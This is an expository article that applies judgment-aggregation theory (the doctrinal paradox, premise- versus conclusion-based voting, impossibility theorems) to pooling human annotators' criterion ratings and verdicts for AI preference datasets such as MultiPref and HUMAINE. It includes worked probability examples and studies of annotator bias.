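Suppose a response is acceptable exactly when it is both accurate and safe. A coalition of annotators is sufficient for a question if the group's answer is yes whenever everyone in the coalition answers yes. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 are sufficient for accuracy. If everyone finds a response safe but only these two find it accurate, the group must call it accurate and safe, and hence acceptable. Only annotators 1 and 2 find it acceptable, so they are sufficient for the verdict too. Similar reasoning shows that any coalition sufficient for the verdict is sufficient for accuracy, and the same holds for safety, so the same coalitions are sufficient for all three questions.

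Now suppose annotators 1 and 3 are also sufficient. Let annotators 1 and 2 call a response accurate, and let 1 and 3 call it safe. The group must again call it acceptable, although only annotator 1 does, so annotator 1 is sufficient alone. In general, the overlap of any two sufficient coalitions is sufficient. Taking overlaps repeatedly leads to a smallest sufficient coalition, and the group says yes only if every member of that coalition does.

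With this combination rule, the smallest coalition can include everyone. The group then calls a response accurate, safe or acceptable only if every annotator does. The labels are always consistent and the annotators have equal power, but one careless annotator on a panel of twenty can fail any response on any criterion.

Many combination rules don't allow even that. Nehring and Puppe found that non-dictatorial aggregation rules exist only for agendas they call conjunctive. An agenda with one verdict that depends on every criterion is conjunctive when exactly one combination of answers makes the verdict true, or exactly one makes it false. "Accurate and safe" qualifies. So does "flag the response if it breaks any of three policies", because only a response with no breaches goes unflagged. "Better on at least two of three criteria" doesn't qualify, so only dictatorial rules exist for it.

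In the two-of-three case, suppose the group gives X a criterion only if annotators 1 and 2 both do. Annotator 1 favors Y on accuracy, annotator 2 favors Y on clarity, and all other judgments favor X. Each annotator then favors X on at least two criteria and prefers it overall. But the group gives X only one criterion, so it must prefer Y even though every annotator prefers X.

Nehring and Puppe's hiring example resembles how annotators score responses. A department gives a candidate up to 10 points for research and up to 10 for teaching. If a hire requires at least 7 points on each, unanimity is a consistent rule. If it requires a total of at least 10, only dictatorships are consistent. Suppose some members give 4 and 6 and the others give 6 and 4. Everyone's total is 10, but under a unanimity rule the candidate gets only the points that everyone agrees on, 4 and 4, for a total of 8.

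This is consistent with the earlier proof that averages give the same result in either order, because averaging violates independence. A rating amounts to a series of yes-or-no answers about whether it is at least 1 point, at least 2 points, and so on. Under independence, whether the group's rating is at least 5 can depend only on who gave at least 5, but an average also depends on how far above or below 5 each person went. Nehring and Puppe find independence less plausible for scores that measure amounts than for grades like "good" and "poor". Developers who use numerical ratings and fixed weights, and want the average weighted score, can ignore these theorems.

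Otherwise, majority votes can conflict even with a single criterion. Suppose three annotators rate a response's verbosity at 0, 2 and 4, and it passes with a rating of 1, 2 or 3. Two annotators reject it, one because it is too short and the other because it is too long. But two rate it at least 1, and two rate it below 4, so majority votes on the two limits pass it. Nehring and Puppe show that a "good but not too good" requirement like this again leaves only dictatorships. More generally, they prove that logical links among the criteria never create new possibilities.

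Asking annotators to vote on the combination rule leaves even fewer ways to aggregate their judgments. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) analyzes the contract case with the legal rule itself on the agenda, and finds that independence and respect for unanimous judgments are then enough to imply dictatorship. A developer who writes "acceptable means accurate and safe" into the guidelines at least keeps the unanimity rule as an option.

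### Independence for the criteria alone

The premise-based procedure violates independence on the verdict because it ignores the annotators' votes on the verdict. *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2010) therefore requires independence only for the premises. For everything else, including the verdict, it requires only that the group accept whatever its members unanimously accept. Majority voting on the criteria can violate even this requirement with just three annotators, each of whom prefers the response they judge better on more criteria.

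| | Accuracy | Clarity | Length | Tone | Formatting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | X | Y | Y | X | X | X |
| Annotator 2 | Y | X | Y | X | X | X |
| Annotator 3 | Y | Y | X | X | X | X |
| Majority | Y, 2–1 | Y, 2–1 | Y, 2–1 | X, 3–0 | X, 3–0 | X, 3–0 |

Y wins three of the five criteria, so the premise-based procedure picks Y. Nobody prefers Y.

Dietrich and Mongin worked out exactly when this kind of problem has no good solution. Their conditions use the idea of a minimally inconsistent set, which is a contradictory set of propositions that stops being contradictory if any one of them is removed. For a group of three or more, every rule that meets their requirements is a dictatorship if and only if four conditions hold:

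- (a) Some minimally inconsistent set contains at least three premises.
- (b) Some minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent when two of its premises change to their negations.
- (c) A chain of entailments connects every premise to every other, where each step may use further propositions from the agenda.
- (d) The premises together settle everything else on the agenda.

Under conditions (a) to (c), one person controls the premises, and (d) extends that control to the verdict. If the group may leave some questions open, (a) to (c) lead to an oligarchy over the premises.

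The best-of-five rule in the table meets all four conditions. "X wins on accuracy", "X wins on clarity", "X wins on length" and "Y is better overall" form a minimally inconsistent set with three premises, and negating two of those premises makes the set consistent. The chain has a link because, if X wins on length and Y is better overall, "X wins on accuracy" entails "Y wins on clarity". So no choice of thresholds for the separate criteria can fix the example for every set of answers, unless one annotator decides everything.

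Shorter lists of criteria can be safer. Dietrich and Mongin note that "accurate and safe" fails conditions (a) and (c). Majority voting on those two criteria can't overturn a unanimous rejection, because any two majorities share a person, and someone who judged the response both accurate and safe would have to accept it. The best-of-three rule also fails (a).

A checklist of three items that must all pass lies in between. As in the earlier three-criterion example, majority votes on the items can pass a response that every annotator rejects. Under a variant of the theorem, (a) alone leads to dictatorship if extra support never hurts and the developer uses the same test for passing an item as for failing it. The developer can avoid this by making an item harder to pass than to fail. With k items, suppose a pass requires more than (k − 1)/k of the annotators. If all n annotators reject the response,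 each has failed at least one item, so they give at most (k − 1)n passes in total, too few for every item to meet the threshold. On a ten-item checklist, though, each item needs approval from more than 90% of annotators.

### What the ways out cost

The premise-based procedure always gives consistent labels if the criteria are logically independent of each other, but someone has to decide which questions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that nothing about a proposition marks it as a premise. In the three-annotator example, majorities find the response accurate, safe and unacceptable. A developer can keep any two of these answers and deduce the third:

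- Accurate and safe, so acceptable.
- Accurate but unacceptable, so unsafe.
- Safe but unacceptable, so inaccurate.

The second and third options are not absurd, because people can be surer that a response is bad than about why it is bad. If the developer settles the questions one at a time and deduces an answer whenever earlier answers imply it, the result depends on the order of the questions.

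The conclusion-based procedure avoids this choice by pooling only the verdicts, so the group has no position on the criteria. A verdict is enough to train a reward model on pairs, but it doesn't show which fault the response had.

Under a distance-based rule, the developer chooses the complete, consistent set of answers that contradicts the fewest of the annotators' answers. In the example, "accurate, safe, acceptable" contradicts four, because annotators 2 and 3 each disagree with it on one criterion and on the verdict. "Accurate, unsafe, unacceptable" and "inaccurate, safe, unacceptable" also contradict four each, so the three sets tie. The response fails if answers on the verdict count double and passes if answers on the criteria do. The choice of distance can therefore decide the label. Mongin notes that these rules also give up independence.

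Supermajorities keep the labels consistent by leaving some questions open. If a label needs the support of more than two-thirds of the annotators, p, q and "not (p and q)" can't all have that much support. Fewer than a third of the annotators would reject each, so at least one would accept all three, which is inconsistent. List and Pettit give a general threshold of (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of questions. List and Puppe report that k can instead be the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set, which is sometimes smaller. For the best-of-five rule, this lowers the threshold from five-sixths to three-quarters.

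In the three-annotator example, no answer has more than two-thirds support, so the response gets no labels. Deducing missing labels can bring back the original problem. Suppose seven of ten annotators find a response accurate and seven find it safe, but only four find it both. Support for each criterion exceeds two-thirds, but the overall verdict gets no label. Deducing the verdict from the two criteria then labels the response acceptable, even though only four of the ten annotators support that verdict.

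A developer could also use a single annotator's labels for each item, as Kaufmann and colleagues did with MultiPref, which has four annotators per item. The labels for each item are then as consistent as the person who gave them. But the developer discards three of the four opinions it paid for, and a careless annotator's answers enter the data uncorrected.

Majority voting gives consistent answers if the annotators can be lined up so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) calls this condition unidimensional alignment. With an odd number of annotators, the one in the middle is in the majority on every proposition, so the majority's answers are the same as that person's and therefore consistent.

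Differences in strictness could produce such a line. A lenient annotator might pass a response on accuracy and safety, a moderate one on accuracy only, and a strict one on neither. The group's answers would then match the moderate annotator's. No such line is possible in the doctrinal paradox, because annotator 1, the only one to accept the verdict, must stand at one end, and annotators 2 and 3 would both have to stand next to annotator 1. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring a group closer to alignment, but annotators usually work alone, and those with different expertise may well notice different faults.

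Finally, the developer could keep the inconsistent labels. List and Pettit dismiss this option because a group can't act on a contradiction. But a dataset only records the labels, so "accurate", "safe" and "unacceptable" can be stored in three columns without harm until someone trains a model to satisfy the rule that connects them.

### Whether preference data meets the conditions

If annotators may combine any answers on the criteria with any verdict, no combination is inconsistent. Majority votes on the criteria can then favor Y while the majority vote on the verdict favors X, and the theorems don't rule this out because it involves no contradiction. The annotators may have weighed the criteria differently, or cared about something that wasn't on the form. For example, a response could lose on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and still win overall because it was funnier.

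In *Justifiable Group Choice*, Nehring and Puppe (2009) analyze decisions that the criteria only partly settle. They say this can happen, for example, because people agree only partly on how the criteria bear on the decision, or because the group can elicit only some of the relevant criteria. Both are plausible descriptions of preference annotation.

In one example, an editor asks three referees whether a paper is correct, whether it is original, and whether to publish it. The editor must reject an incorrect paper and accept one that is both correct and original, but can either accept or reject a correct, unoriginal paper. Because of this leeway, the editor can consistently decide correctness and publication by majority vote and call the paper original only if all three referees do. However, this lets any one referee block the verdict that the paper is original.

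Even a weak rule linking the criteria to the verdict can bring the conflict back. Suppose the guidelines require annotators to prefer a response that is better on every listed criterion, and leave them free in all other cases. This rule, a form of Pareto dominance, seems hard to object to. But in the earlier table, all five annotators obey it, and Y still wins all three criteria while X wins the vote. Using different thresholds for the criteria would not solve the problem. Nehring and Puppe proved that when some answers on the criteria force a yes verdict and others force a no, a group that decides the verdict by majority and pools each criterion separately must give someone a veto on a criterion.

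Requirements that work in only one direction are easier to satisfy. Suppose a response with a serious factual error or a serious safety problem must fail, but annotators can otherwise decide as they like. Anyone who approves a response must then also judge it free of both faults. If a majority approves the response, a majority also judges it free of each fault, so majority voting on every question gives consistent results.

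Letting people use personal weights does not always avoid the problem, either. List and Puppe describe a 2007 working paper by M. Miller in which people disagree about how the premises bear on the conclusion. Under conditions that List and Puppe call reasonable, only certain kinds of oligarchy give the group a rational set of judgments. A developer who lets annotators use their own rules, but still wants the pooled labels to follow some rule, may have the same problem.

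The table applies the test to some common annotation schemes, including the datasets introduced earlier.

| Scheme | Do the recorded criteria settle the verdict? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist on which every item must pass | Yes | Pooling each question separately leaves only oligarchies, such as unanimity |
| Flag for any policy breach | Yes | The same, except that one annotator can raise a flag instead of blocking a pass |
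| Preference for the response that wins most of three or more criteria | Yes | Pooling each question separately leaves only dictatorships |
| Numerical ratings with fixed weights | Yes | No conflict if the developer averages scores, but possible conflict with votes |
| HelpSteer2 preferences | No; the guidelines also rank formatting, which is not among the rated attributes | The ratings and preferences can differ without contradiction |
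| MultiPref and HUMAINE | No | The criteria and the verdict can differ without contradiction |
| JudgmentBench | Yes for the rubric total, no for the choice between documents | The two methods can favor different documents without contradiction |

A "yes" in the table also holds only if annotators follow the guidelines. If someone marks a response as passing every item on a checklist and then rejects it, that person's answers are already inconsistent before any pooling. Developers can find such cases by computing the verdict that each annotator's answers imply and comparing it with the verdict they gave.

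### Comparison with Arrow's theorem

Arrow's impossibility theorem is about rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. The rule must work for every combination of personal rankings. The group ranking must be transitive, so if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It must put one option above another if everyone does, and it must order each pair using only people's rankings of that pair. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets these requirements.

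In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compared their own theorem with Arrow's. A ranking can be rewritten as a set of judgments such as "A is better than B", with transitivity as the logical link between them. Condorcet's voting cycle then becomes a case of the discursive dilemma. Neither theorem follows directly from the other. List and Pettit's requires anonymity and systematicity, which are stronger than Arrow's non-dictatorship and independence conditions respectively, but it doesn't require the group to respect unanimity. Researchers later derived Arrow's theorem for strict rankings from more general results on judgment aggregation.

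A single question about two responses avoids both problems. May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. The doctrinal paradox becomes possible with multiple criteria, and cycles become possible with three or more responses. In JudgmentBench, where lawyers compare every pair of three documents, the pooled choices could form a cycle even if each lawyer's own choices are transitive. A reward model that gives each document a single score can't reproduce a cycle, so its scores would contradict the majority choice on at least one pair.

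## Which order of aggregation is more often right

If each response really is either acceptable or unacceptable, one order of aggregation can be right more often than the other. Which one depends mostly on how many of the responses are acceptable.

### Three annotators who are right 70 per cent of the time

Suppose again that a response is acceptable only if it is both accurate and safe. Three annotators each judge each criterion correctly with probability p = 0.7, whatever the truth is, and all six judgments are independent. A majority is right about a given criterion if all three annotators are right or exactly two are:

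M = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If the response meets both criteria, the premise-based procedure approves it when both majorities are right, which has probability M² = 0.61. Under the conclusion-based procedure, an annotator approves the response only if they are right about both criteria, which has probability p² = 0.49. Replacing p with 0.49 in the formula for M gives 0.485, so three annotators do slightly worse than one. Majority voting raises accuracy when each annotator is right more than half the time and lowers it when they are right less often than that.

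If the response is accurate but unsafe, the premise-based procedure wrongly approves it only when the majority is right about accuracy and wrong about safety, which has probability 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.17. A single annotator wrongly approves it with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so a majority of three does so with probability 0.11. If the response fails both criteria, the premise-based procedure wrongly approves it with probability 0.216² = 0.05. A single annotator does so with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and a majority of three does so with probability 0.02.

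| The response meets | Premise-based is correct | Conclusion-based is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| One criterion | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Neither criterion | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The conclusion-based procedure accepts an item only when a majority of people each judge that it meets both criteria. It therefore rejects more items, both good and bad, and whenever the two procedures disagree, it is the one that rejects.

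How often each procedure is right therefore depends on the mix of responses. If each criterion is met half the time, independently of the other, both procedures are right about 81 per cent of the time. If each is met 90 per cent of the time, the premise-based procedure is right more often, by 66 per cent to 56. If each is met only 20 per cent of the time, the conclusion-based procedure is right more often, by 93 per cent to 90.

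Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, compared the two procedures in general form and found the premise-based procedure more reliable in most cases. A shorter version, in *Democracy and Argument*, uses the example of a university department that grants tenure only to people who are good at both teaching and research. The conclusion-based procedure tends to do better when there are few voters, when they are not very skilled, and when few candidates meet the standard. Its advantage comes from voters who correctly reject a candidate for mistaken reasons. For example, an annotator who judges an accurate but unsafe response to be inaccurate but safe gets both criteria wrong and still correctly rejects the response.

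List argues against summarizing accuracy in one number, because a medical test that always comes back negative scores very well when the disease is rare. The objection applies to the 20 per cent case above, where only 4 per cent of responses are acceptable. A developer who rejected every response without reading it would be right 96 per cent of the time, more often than either procedure.

### When a wrong approval costs more

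A developer can avoid the problem with averages by looking only at cases in which the two procedures disagree. With three annotators and two criteria, each criterion has passed 2–1 in these cases. The extra vote in favor multiplies the odds that the criterion is met by p/(1 − p), or 7/3. Starting from even odds, each criterion becomes 70 per cent likely to be met, and the chance that both are met is 49 per cent, so the two procedures are almost equally likely to be right. If 90 per cent of responses meet each criterion, the chance that the response is acceptable after the same votes is 91 per cent.

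Let P be that chance, and suppose a wrong approval is c times as bad as a wrong rejection. Approving has an expected loss of c(1 − P) and rejecting has an expected loss of P, so the developer should approve only if P is greater than c/(c + 1). With P at 91 per cent, the premise-based label is the better choice unless a wrong approval is more than about ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, which it could easily be if the response might give dangerous medical advice. With P at 49 per cent, the developer should reject even if the two mistakes are equally bad.

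*The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares aggregation rules by their rates of true and false positives and negatives. It concludes that a rule can be called best only relative to a chosen model of the voters and measure of performance.

### More annotators and less convenient assumptions

Adding annotators mostly helps the premise-based procedure. When the number of annotators increases from three to five, that procedure's chance of approving a good response rises from 0.61 to 0.70, while the conclusion-based procedure's chance falls from 0.485 to 0.481.

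The reason is the Condorcet jury theorem. If independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. This holds for each criterion when annotators judge it correctly 65 per cent of the time. But as List points out, these annotators recognize a response that meets both criteria only 42 per cent of the time, so a majority vote on the verdict becomes almost certain to reject such a response as the group grows. With 101 such annotators, the premise-based procedure approves more than 99 per cent of good responses, while the conclusion-based procedure approves about 6 per cent. Above the 71 per cent threshold for accuracy on each criterion, both procedures become reliable in large groups. List shows that for bad responses, the conclusion-based procedure becomes reliable faster as the group grows.

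If annotators are better at judging one criterion than the other, their chance of recognizing a response that is good on both is the product of their chances of judging each criterion correctly. Someone who is right about clarity 90 per cent of the time and about accuracy 55 per cent of the time recognizes such a response just under half the time. Three such annotators approve the response with probability 0.56 under the premise-based procedure and 0.49 under the conclusion-based one.

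Annotators can also differ in skill. Franz Dietrich, in an article for *Social Choice and Welfare*, describes the known result that the best rule for a yes-or-no question weights each independent voter by the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. For an annotator who is equally good at spotting a yes and a no, that weight is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the annotator is right. An annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 70 per cent of the time gets 0.85, so the first should outvote two of the second. The premise-based procedure can weight each person differently on each criterion, so that a doctor counts for more on medical accuracy and an editor on clarity, whereas a vote on the verdict allows each person only one weight.

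Errors can be correlated across criteria or across annotators. If each annotator is always either right about both criteria or wrong about both, the two procedures agree, and each approves a good response with probability 0.78 in the three-person example. Errors shared between annotators are more serious. If every annotator believes a fluent but false claim, both procedures approve it, and hiring more people from the same pool doesn't help. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that the jury theorem still holds when voters share some common influence, as long as it isn't overwhelming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes rival theorems in which even enormous groups remain fallible, or in which a small group is best.

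All of this assumes that annotators find the criteria easier to judge than the verdict. List gives an example where the verdict is easier. Experts judge whether a space shuttle is safe to fly, and if a part is faulty, each expert will probably sense that something is wrong but may blame the wrong part.

Annotators could easily be in the same position. Suppose a response fails one of three criteria. Each of three annotators has a 75 per cent chance of noticing a problem: a 35 per cent chance of blaming the right criterion and a 20 per cent chance of blaming each of the others. The conclusion-based procedure rejects the response 84 per cent of the time. The premise-based procedure rejects it only if at least two annotators blame the same criterion, which happens 49 per cent of the time. With more annotators, the first figure approaches 100 per cent, while the second approaches zero because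 most annotators don't blame the same criterion. So the premise-based procedure is a poor choice if people can recognize a bad response but can't reliably say what is wrong with it. How closely real annotators' verdicts follow their criterion judgments is an empirical question.

### Being right for the right reasons

A developer who wants to use the criterion labels as well as the verdict needs both to be correct. Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that the premise-based procedure is always better by this standard. It succeeds if a majority is right about accuracy and a majority, possibly made up of different people, is right about safety, while the conclusion-based procedure succeeds only if the same majority is right about both. In the three-person example, the probability of success is 0.61 for the premise-based procedure and 0.49 for the conclusion-based procedure, whether the response is good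 or bad.

Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, consider this comparison unfair. A vote on the verdict produces no answers on the criteria, so Bovens and Rabinowicz had to use a modified procedure that looks for an absolute majority behind one complete set of answers, and they counted the lack of such a majority as an error. Hartmann and Sprenger replace this procedure with a plurality rule that picks the most popular complete set and breaks ties by a fixed convention. In the three-person example, the plurality rule gets every answer right with probability 0.57, which is closer to the premise-based procedure's 0.61.

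Hartmann and Sprenger also prove that no unbiased rule beats the premise-based procedure at this task if annotators are right more than half the time. A rule is unbiased if it treats a yes and a no alike on every criterion. Such a rule's accuracy doesn't depend on how common good responses are, so the proof only has to find the best rule for the case where every combination of true answers is equally likely. In that case, the most likely combination agrees with the majority on each criterion, and the premise-based procedure picks that combination. They add that the gain over the plurality rule is often small.

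### Misreporting criteria to change the verdict

The calculations so far assume that annotators answer honestly. In the original example of the doctrinal paradox, the premise-based procedure approves a response that annotators 2 and 3 would both reject. If annotator 2, who finds the response accurate but unsafe, cares mainly about getting it rejected, they can call it inaccurate as well. Accuracy then fails 2–1, and the procedure rejects the response. Annotator 3 can get the same result by calling it unsafe.

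When people vote yes or no on the verdict itself, nobody has a reason to misreport their view, since voting against it can only help the other side. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, find that conclusion-based voting is less vulnerable to manipulation for this reason. They distinguish people who care most about the outcome from people who care most about getting the group's reasons right, and find that the second kind have no incentive to misreport their judgments on the criteria.

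If everyone cares about the outcome, the best strategy under the premise-based procedure is to pass a response on every criterion or fail it on every criterion. The premise-based verdict then always matches the conclusion-based one. In the example, the response fails under both procedures, but the dataset records it as inaccurate and unsafe even though most annotators believed it was accurate and most believed it was safe. A developer might mistake this pattern for a halo effect, which also leads annotators to give the same answer to every question.

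This is probably not a big problem with crowdworkers, who rarely have a stake in which response wins. The worry is more plausible when people judge political content or models they use themselves. Hiding the combination rule would help little, because an annotator doesn't need to know the weights to see that top marks on every criterion will help a favorite.

Conclusion-based data loses its protection against dishonest reports if the developer averages graded verdicts. With honest verdicts of +1, +1 and −1, the average favors the first response, but the third annotator can reverse it by reporting −3. Bovens and Rabinowicz also mention the danger that people asked only for a verdict may ignore a criterion they were told to consider, or add criteria of their own, and nobody can tell from the vote.

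Whoever writes the list of criteria can also change the result. Suppose two of three annotators find a response inaccurate, one because of a wrong date and the other because of a faulty inference. If they vote on accuracy as a single criterion, the response fails 2–1, but if they vote on facts and reasoning separately, it passes 2–1 on each. Bovens and Rabinowicz call the premise-based procedure unstable because its result can depend on how finely the questions divide the issue. Franz Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems*, treats deliberately choosing the questions to change the result as manipulation by the person who sets the agenda. A developer may change the result by accident when lengthening a rubric.

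### Overturning a unanimous verdict

Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, raises a more basic objection with a courtroom version of the three-item checklist that a response can pass even though every annotator rejects it. Three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires that the defendant had a duty of care, acted negligently, and thereby caused the harm.

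| | Duty? | Negligence? | Causation? | Damages? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

Under the premise-based procedure, the court awards damages that every judge would refuse. This violates the Pareto principle, under which a group should not choose an outcome if all its members prefer another. Nehring calls this conflict the Paretian dilemma and thinks it is more troubling than the ordinary doctrinal paradox, in which the group overrules only a majority of its members. Stricter voting thresholds prevent the conflict in this case, but not under many other combination rules.

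The accuracy calculation partly supports the premise-based procedure. Suppose three annotators, each right 70 per cent of the time, reject a response, each for failing a different criterion. If half of responses meet each criterion, the chance that this one meets all three is only 34 per cent, and the annotators are probably right to reject it. But if 90 per cent of responses meet each criterion, the chance is 87 per cent, and most likely each annotator made one mistake, on a different criterion. This pattern would occur for only about 2 per cent of responses that meet all three criteria.

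Nehring points out that better information cannot justify overruling judges who all know each other's opinions. Annotators usually don't know them, so one who failed a response on causation might reconsider after learning that both colleagues had passed it on that point. The defense also requires that annotators make independent errors and be able to locate a fault. In the shuttle example, three people blaming three different parts is good evidence that something is broken.

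Nehring argues that the force of the Pareto principle depends on whether the group shares an interest or a responsibility. If people are choosing something for themselves, their unanimous preference should normally stand, whatever their reasons. Judges decide on someone else's behalf and must answer for how they decide, so their agreement on the outcome carries less weight. By this reasoning, a developer has little justification for telling users that they all prefer the wrong chatbot, but has a better case for overruling three lawyers who agree on whether a contract summary is correct.

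### The case for reasons that can be inspected

The best argument for the premise-based procedure may rest more on how easily its mistakes can be corrected than on how often it is right. Bovens and Rabinowicz connect the procedure to deliberative democracy, in which citizens should be able to challenge a decision by challenging the reasons for it. When people vote only on the conclusion, those reasons stay private. In annotation, a developer who finds that a response failed on accuracy can send that one question to a specialist. If the only record is three votes against the response, the specialist has to evaluate it from scratch.

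Hartmann and Sprenger give two practical reasons to care whether the reasons behind a verdict are right. A rejected job applicant can contest a decision that rests on a false reason, even if the applicant was unsuitable, and the employer then has to repeat the process. A journal referee who rightly recommends rejection but gives a bad argument loses the editor's trust. They also admit that reasons sometimes don't matter. Suppose a city council turns down a harbor because it would lose money, then learns that it would have been profitable but would have damaged a marine reserve. The council still made the right decision.

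A developer who only needs to know which responses to discard is in much the same position as the council. Bovens and Rabinowicz similarly concede that if knowledge only requires a reliable way of reaching true beliefs, the conclusion-based procedure can sometimes be the better source of it. A developer who wants to tell a model what was wrong with a response needs the criterion labels to be right as well. The premise-based procedure is better for that purpose, provided annotators can identify the faults and report them honestly.

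## How well criterion judgments predict overall verdicts

When an annotator's criterion judgments all favor the same response, that annotator almost always prefers it overall. One annotator's criterion judgments predict another annotator's overall preference much less accurately. Pan and colleagues measured both relationships in MultiPref, where four people judged every pair of responses.

### One person's criteria and verdict

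Pan and colleagues tried to predict each annotator's overall verdict from the same person's judgments of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. They predicted that the annotator would prefer a response if it Pareto-dominated the other, and made no prediction if neither response dominated. The rule has no weights to fit. They used earlier annotations only to select annotators with enough judgments to study, which left 80 annotators and 4,847 later judgments.

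The rule gave a prediction for 3,369 of those judgments. Annotators called the pair a tie overall in 100 of them, and preferred the dominated response in 23 of the other 3,269, or 0.7 per cent.

Pan and colleagues then kept each annotator's verdict but replaced the annotator's three criterion judgments with the average of the other three annotators' judgments. This changes which pairs have a dominant response, so they compared the two versions only on the 2,707 non-tie verdicts for which both gave a prediction. The annotator's own judgments predicted the wrong response in 16 of these cases, and the others' average did so in 780.

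Averaging might have caused the gap, because the average of three people's judgments can be a view that none of them holds. To check, the researchers also used the judgments of a single other annotator, chosen without looking at anyone's answers. This gave 2,175 firm verdicts that all three versions could predict.

| Source of the criterion judgments | Firm verdicts | Wrong predictions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
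| The annotator | 2,707 | 16 | 0.6% |
| Average of the three others | 2,707 | 780 | 28.8% |
| The annotator | 2,175 | 12 | 0.6% |
| One other annotator | 2,175 | 651 | 29.9% |
| Average of the three others | 2,175 | 590 | 27.1% |

One other person's judgments gave about as high an error rate as the average of three, so averaging doesn't explain the gap. For 73 of the 80 annotators, their own judgments gave a lower error rate than the average of the others', and for the remaining seven the rates were equal, so the gap doesn't come from a few unusual annotators either.

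An error rate of 29 per cent is poor, but much better than the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Differences in how annotators weight the criteria can't explain the errors, because a dominant response wins under any positive weights. When the predictions differ, the annotators must have disagreed about the criteria, for example about which response was more helpful. People's verdicts nearly always match their own criterion judgments when one response is dominant, so 30 per cent is probably close to the rate at which two annotators' verdicts conflict on these pairs. The audit therefore mostly measures disagreement between people, and gives little reason to think that these three criteria are the wrong ones.

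The 0.6 per cent figure also gives no information about conflict pairs, in which each response is better than the other on at least one criterion. The rule makes no prediction for these pairs, so it cannot be wrong about them, but they are the pairs on which the choice of combination rule matters.

MultiPref has few conflict pairs. Of the 1,478 judgments for which the rule gave no prediction, 1,232 were overall ties, which leaves 246 firm verdicts, or 7 per cent of the total. In the earlier annotations, 13 of the 80 annotators had no conflict pairs, although each had judged at least 50 pairs. Pan and colleagues also used up to four of each person's earlier conflict pairs to narrow down that person's weights. This allowed 106 extra predictions, of which 16, or 15 per cent, were wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that people's verdicts are much harder to predict when the criteria conflict,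 even from their own judgments.

### Good criteria or a halo effect

There are two ways to explain why an annotator's criterion judgments closely fit their own overall verdict. The three criteria may capture most of what annotators care about, so the verdict follows from them. Or the annotator may show a halo effect, first deciding which response is better, perhaps because of its tone, and then marking it as more helpful and more truthful to match.

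If annotators judge the criteria first and base the verdict on them, the dataset has three useful labels in addition to the verdict. If they reach the verdict first, the criterion labels are largely copies of it and will often mislead a developer who uses them to find out what was wrong with a response. The scarcity of conflict pairs in MultiPref fits a halo effect, but it also fits the possibility that better models are better at most things.

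The pilot study for HUMAINE has the same ambiguity. Petrova and colleagues asked 514 people to complete six everyday tasks with different AI models and rate the experience on 30 qualities. When the team tried to fit a five-factor model, the estimated correlation between "task effectiveness" and "reasoning" was 1.006. A real correlation cannot exceed 1, so the two factors can't be told apart from these ratings. The eight items grouped under "core task performance and reasoning" had a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely items move together, of 0.969, which implies an average correlation of about 0.8 if the items have equal variance. The team concludes that people don't seem to make fine distinctions between many of these qualities. Still, an AI model that reasons well probably completes tasks better, so high correlations alone don't prove a halo effect.

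A better test is to change one quality of a response, keep another the same, and see whether ratings of the second change. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) did this in a quality check for *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showing crowdworkers some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant, but they should have been no less factual than usual and no more likely to contradict themselves. The crowdworkers correctly rated them lower for relevance, but also reported more factual errors and self-contradiction. They did not report more repetition, refusals or formatting errors.

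So the bad impression spread to some criteria but not others. A repeated sentence is easy to see, but checking a fact takes work, and annotators who skip it may rely on their general impression. Alternatively, some annotators might have counted a correct statement about the wrong topic as a factual error, although the instructions told them to judge factuality regardless of the request.

A second experiment by Hosking and colleagues found that a confident tone affected judgments of truthfulness. Hidden instructions told models to answer either authoritatively or as if unsure of the topic. Crowdworkers then marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 responses for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive responses. They reported a higher rate of factual errors in the unsure responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers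 found a lower rate. The unsure responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

AI annotators can show a similar bias. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had them judge business models, with a line added to the prompt saying that a famous investor, a famous entrepreneur or an unknown person backed the business model. The famous names shifted the annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points. The same design would work with people. Researchers could give two groups identical responses, tell one group that a respected lab made the AI model, and see whether that group gives higher truthfulness ratings.

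MultiPref's existing data would allow a different test, which correlates one annotator's judgment of helpfulness with two judgments of truthfulness, one by the same annotator and one by another. If helpful responses tend to be more truthful, both correlations should be high. An impression that only one annotator has would raise only the same-annotator correlation. The test would miss impressions that annotators share, such as trust in a confident tone, so it would need to be combined with fact-checking.

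### Ties and rankings in HUMAINE

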